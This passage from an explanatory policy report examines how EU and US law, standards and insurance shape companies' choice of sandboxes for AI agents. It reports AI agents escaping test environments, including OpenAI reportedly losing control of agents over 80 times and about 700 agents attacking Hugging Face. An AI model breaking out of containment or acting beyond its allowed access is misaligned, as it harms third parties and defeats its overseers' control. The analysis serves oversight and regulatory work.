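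The dispute may soon reach a formal stage. The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about their security practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents.

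Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. Its sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is studying the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

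A finding against the companies wouldn't by itself fix their sandboxes. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could simply say it had shut down one model and switched to another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify what they can demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company solves its safety problems. Such limits would have directly addressed the failure in Irregular's tests.

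### European rules for software products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. National authorities will enforce them, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

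One of those duties is to ship products in a secure default configuration, to the extent that the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows a need. From 2027, a company that sells a coding agent with its sandbox off by default may have to justify that choice. It could argue that other safeguards are enough. Anthropic, for example, might point to auto mode. The Act doesn't settle whether that argument is good enough, but it would require the manufacturer to document its reasoning.

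The Act also covers some sandbox software directly, classing hypervisors (including virtual machine monitors) and container runtimes as important products that normally need an outside assessment. This could help buyers who can't judge isolation strength themselves. Makers of open-source versions can assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially mostly falls outside the Act. Many firms rent sandboxes purely as a cloud service, and these also mostly fall outside it.

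The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, through each member state's own law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can consider security requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker exploited the defect.

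Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and only for certain kinds of harm. If a defect causes an agent on a home computer to wipe someone's family photos, the agent's maker may have to pay. If the same agent deletes a company's repository, the company can't claim, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face couldn't claim either. The directive therefore raises the manufacturer's share of some consumer losses but leaves most business losses to contracts and national law.

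It also leaves room for argument about escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that manufacturers can claim that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that claim should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, favours new liability rules.

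The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, already applies to many ordinary deployers. It requires any organisation handling personal data to protect it in a way that suits the risk. Organisations must also consider the cost of that protection, so a company may lawfully decide that a microVM is too expensive for a low-risk job. The company would find that decision much harder to defend if its agent could read a whole customer database and the microVM cost a third of a cent per run.

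### American lawsuits and a draft bill

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". No court has ruled on these allegations.

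California is relying on two general laws because it has no law requiring a particular sandbox. One bans unfair business practices, and the other lets the state act against public nuisances, meaning interference with shared community rights. The state also argues that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's tests, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). In the terms used earlier, California wants OpenAI to raise its s.

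The fines might do little to raise it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, compared with 27 cases it had made public. The fines would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or $3.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a violation. The larger sum is about the most that microVMs would have added to the cost of Reflection's training run.

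The other remedies could cost far more. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, end the practices and remove the nuisance. A court order could require a particular standard of isolation, though it would bind only OpenAI. The case could also bring out internal documents on why OpenAI built its test environment as it did, which the published investigations didn't examine.

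Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

Congress could make liability clearer. The SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

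The bill would put liability on the companies that choose agents' defaults, which could make them more willing to turn sandboxes on by default. But a developer can't see whether a customer has put an agent in a microVM or given it full access to a server. If the customer bears none of the loss, it has even less reason to pay for isolation. Developers might respond by requiring isolation in their contracts or refusing to run certain tasks without it.

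### Standards and government purchasing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards for the US government. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents, including how to limit and monitor what they can access, and the next month the center began an initiative on agent standards. Companies can ignore NIST's guidance unless a law or contract makes it binding.

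NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* (2017) recommends that containers share a kernel only if they have the same purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats. By that standard, an agent that reads strangers' web pages shouldn't share a kernel with the payroll system. Nine years later, Kubernetes still lets pods share a kernel by default, so the guide alone hasn't changed that default.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), non-binding guidance from national cyber agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, recommends allowing only approved network connections and running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, which it treats as alternatives. In 2026 the same countries' agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, also non-binding, which urges organisations to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency.

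Government purchasing requirements have more force because a supplier that fails them loses the sale. Cloud services used by US federal agencies generally have to meet NIST's list of security controls. Ordinary operating systems already provide the process isolation that the list requires. Systems of moderate or high sensitivity must also block network traffic at their boundaries unless someone has approved it. The requirements are therefore weak for the compute boundary but fairly strict for the network, where the 2026 incidents began.

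Private certification could help other buyers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it links to independent audits and insurance. Anderson's warning about vendors who shop for lenient evaluators applies here too. The link to insurance should help, because an insurer that relies on a lenient audit pays for the resulting breaches. A certificate is useful for isolation only if the auditor tests the actual configuration, since a document stating that sandboxes were offline would have been wrong at Irregular.

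### Insurance

Insurance can weaken a company's reasons to isolate its agents. Suppose a company that bears $5 million of a breach buys a policy that covers $4 million of it. If the premium is the same whatever sandbox the company uses, the value to it of a stronger sandbox falls from $100,000 a year to $20,000, because the insurer now gets the other $80,000 of the benefit. The insurer can correct this by offering an $80,000 discount for strong isolation. The stronger sandbox is then worth $100,000 a year to the company again, but the company still won't pay $200,000 for it. Insurance prices the losses that the law already assigns to a company, so it can't by itself give the company a reason to prevent the other $45 million in losses.

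Some insurers are avoiding AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the US industry, have let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An exclusion leaves the company to pay its whole share of the loss, which gives it more reason to prevent a breach. But victims lose out if the company can't afford to pay them.

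Other insurers demand security controls, and many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor login after ransomware losses rose around 2020. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, a manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor login, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. If insurers asked about sandboxes in the same way, a company that misconfigured its sandbox could lose its insurance cover as well as its data.

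Evidence that insurance has improved security is thin. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), by MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, found that insurance had done little to raise standards, partly because insurers competing for customers hesitated to ask much of them. It predates most of the stricter requirements. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims. It reported that companies that automatically applied secure settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. These companies are probably careful in other ways too, so the settings may explain only part of the difference.

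Insurers could estimate Δp better than individual companies can. A company with a 2% yearly chance of a breach learns almost nothing about Δp from its own history. An insurer with 10,000 such customers would see about 200 breaches a year and could compare customers that use containers with those that use microVMs, provided it recorded which sandbox each customer uses and how risky that customer's jobs are.

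### Arguments over requiring isolation

Rules that name a technology can go out of date quickly. The EU's code gave virtual machines as an example in 2025, and by August 2026 an ordinary virtual machine had failed to contain a model skilled at hacking. A strict requirement for virtual machines could also exclude gVisor, even though Tencent runs millions of instances of it. The code allows for this by naming sandboxes as one way to meet a stated goal, giving credit for other methods that work at least as well, and recommending a review about every two years.

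That flexibility makes the rule harder to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a company runs a virtual machine, but may need months to show that the company's security was inadequate. A few narrow rules might avoid both difficulties. For example, a regulator could require companies to test automatically, before each job, that an offline sandbox really is offline. The test would work with any sandbox, so it wouldn't become obsolete when sandboxes change.

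Rules that penalize harm don't need to name a technology, but someone has to prove what caused the harm. If an agent leaks a token, the cause could be a kernel flaw, an open network or a key that should never have been in the sandbox. At Irregular, two companies both contributed to the mistake. The Product Liability Directive makes proof easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove fully, a court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. The directive doesn't give business victims this help. It also doesn't help victims who don't know that an agent attacked them, and experts advising the Commission worry that many incidents go unreported.

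Liability can also fall on companies that can't pay or had little control. A startup with $3 million in assets can't lose more than that, so even if it were legally responsible for the full $50 million in the earlier example, cutting its risk by two percentage points would be worth at most $60,000 a year to it. Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive to reduce risk if premiums were lower for stronger isolation. The law could also hold the platform responsible, since it can often fix a weak default for thousands of customers at once. The platform would need some protection from liability when a customer deliberately turns the sandbox off.

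The last objection is that compliance favours large firms. If an outside assessment costs $100,000, a sandbox company with $1 million in revenue spends 10% of its revenue on it, while one with $1 billion spends 0.01%. Some small hosts could leave the market, even if their isolation is good. The EU's code addresses this by allowing simpler compliance for small companies and by applying to few companies. Small deployers can also avoid the fixed cost by renting a sandbox that has already been assessed, but this makes them more dependent on the large hosts.

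A rule can also help firms that would choose strong isolation if they could count on others to do the same. In Kunreuther and Heal's example where isolation costs $220, both companies would be better off if both isolated, but neither does. A penalty of just over $40 for not isolating would make isolation cheaper for each company, whatever the other did. If both complied, neither would pay the penalty, and each would save $60 compared with neither isolating.

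### Which part of the decision each lever changes

| Lever | Main effect on the deployer's sum | Who feels it first | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and code of practice | Adds a penalty for poor protection; raises s after an escape | Makers of the most capable models | Enforceable; reach over tests disputed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Lowers K if isolation comes switched on; makes strength easier to see | Makers of software sold in the EU | Reporting in force; main duties from December 2027 |
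| Product Liability Directive | Raises s for harm to consumers | Makers of agents and other software | Covers products sold after 9 December |
| California's suit | Raises s; an order could require isolation | OpenAI | Undecided |
| SAFE AI Act | Raises s for developers; may lower it for their customers | Developers of AI models | Discussion draft |
| Standards and certificates | Improve estimates of Δp; ready-made designs lower K, audits raise it | Hosts and their customers | Mostly voluntary |
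| Insurance | Lowers s at a flat price; restores it with discounts or exclusions | Policyholders | Exclusions and required controls both in use |

These measures make weak isolation more expensive, or strong isolation easier to adopt, by enough to outweigh C, the running cost. None of them directly reduces C. If C is only a third of a cent per run, as in the low estimate for microVMs, a modest change in any other term could determine whether a deployer chooses weak or strong isolation.

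Raising the company's share of the loss in the earlier example could change its decision, but a court may take years to establish that share, and a team that never compares it with the price of the sandbox won't notice the change. Suppose switching makes up $120,000 of the $200,000 yearly price. If a supplier shipped the sandbox ready to use and cut the switching cost to $10,000, the total would fall to $90,000, and the company would save money by adopting it even though it still bore only a tenth of the loss.
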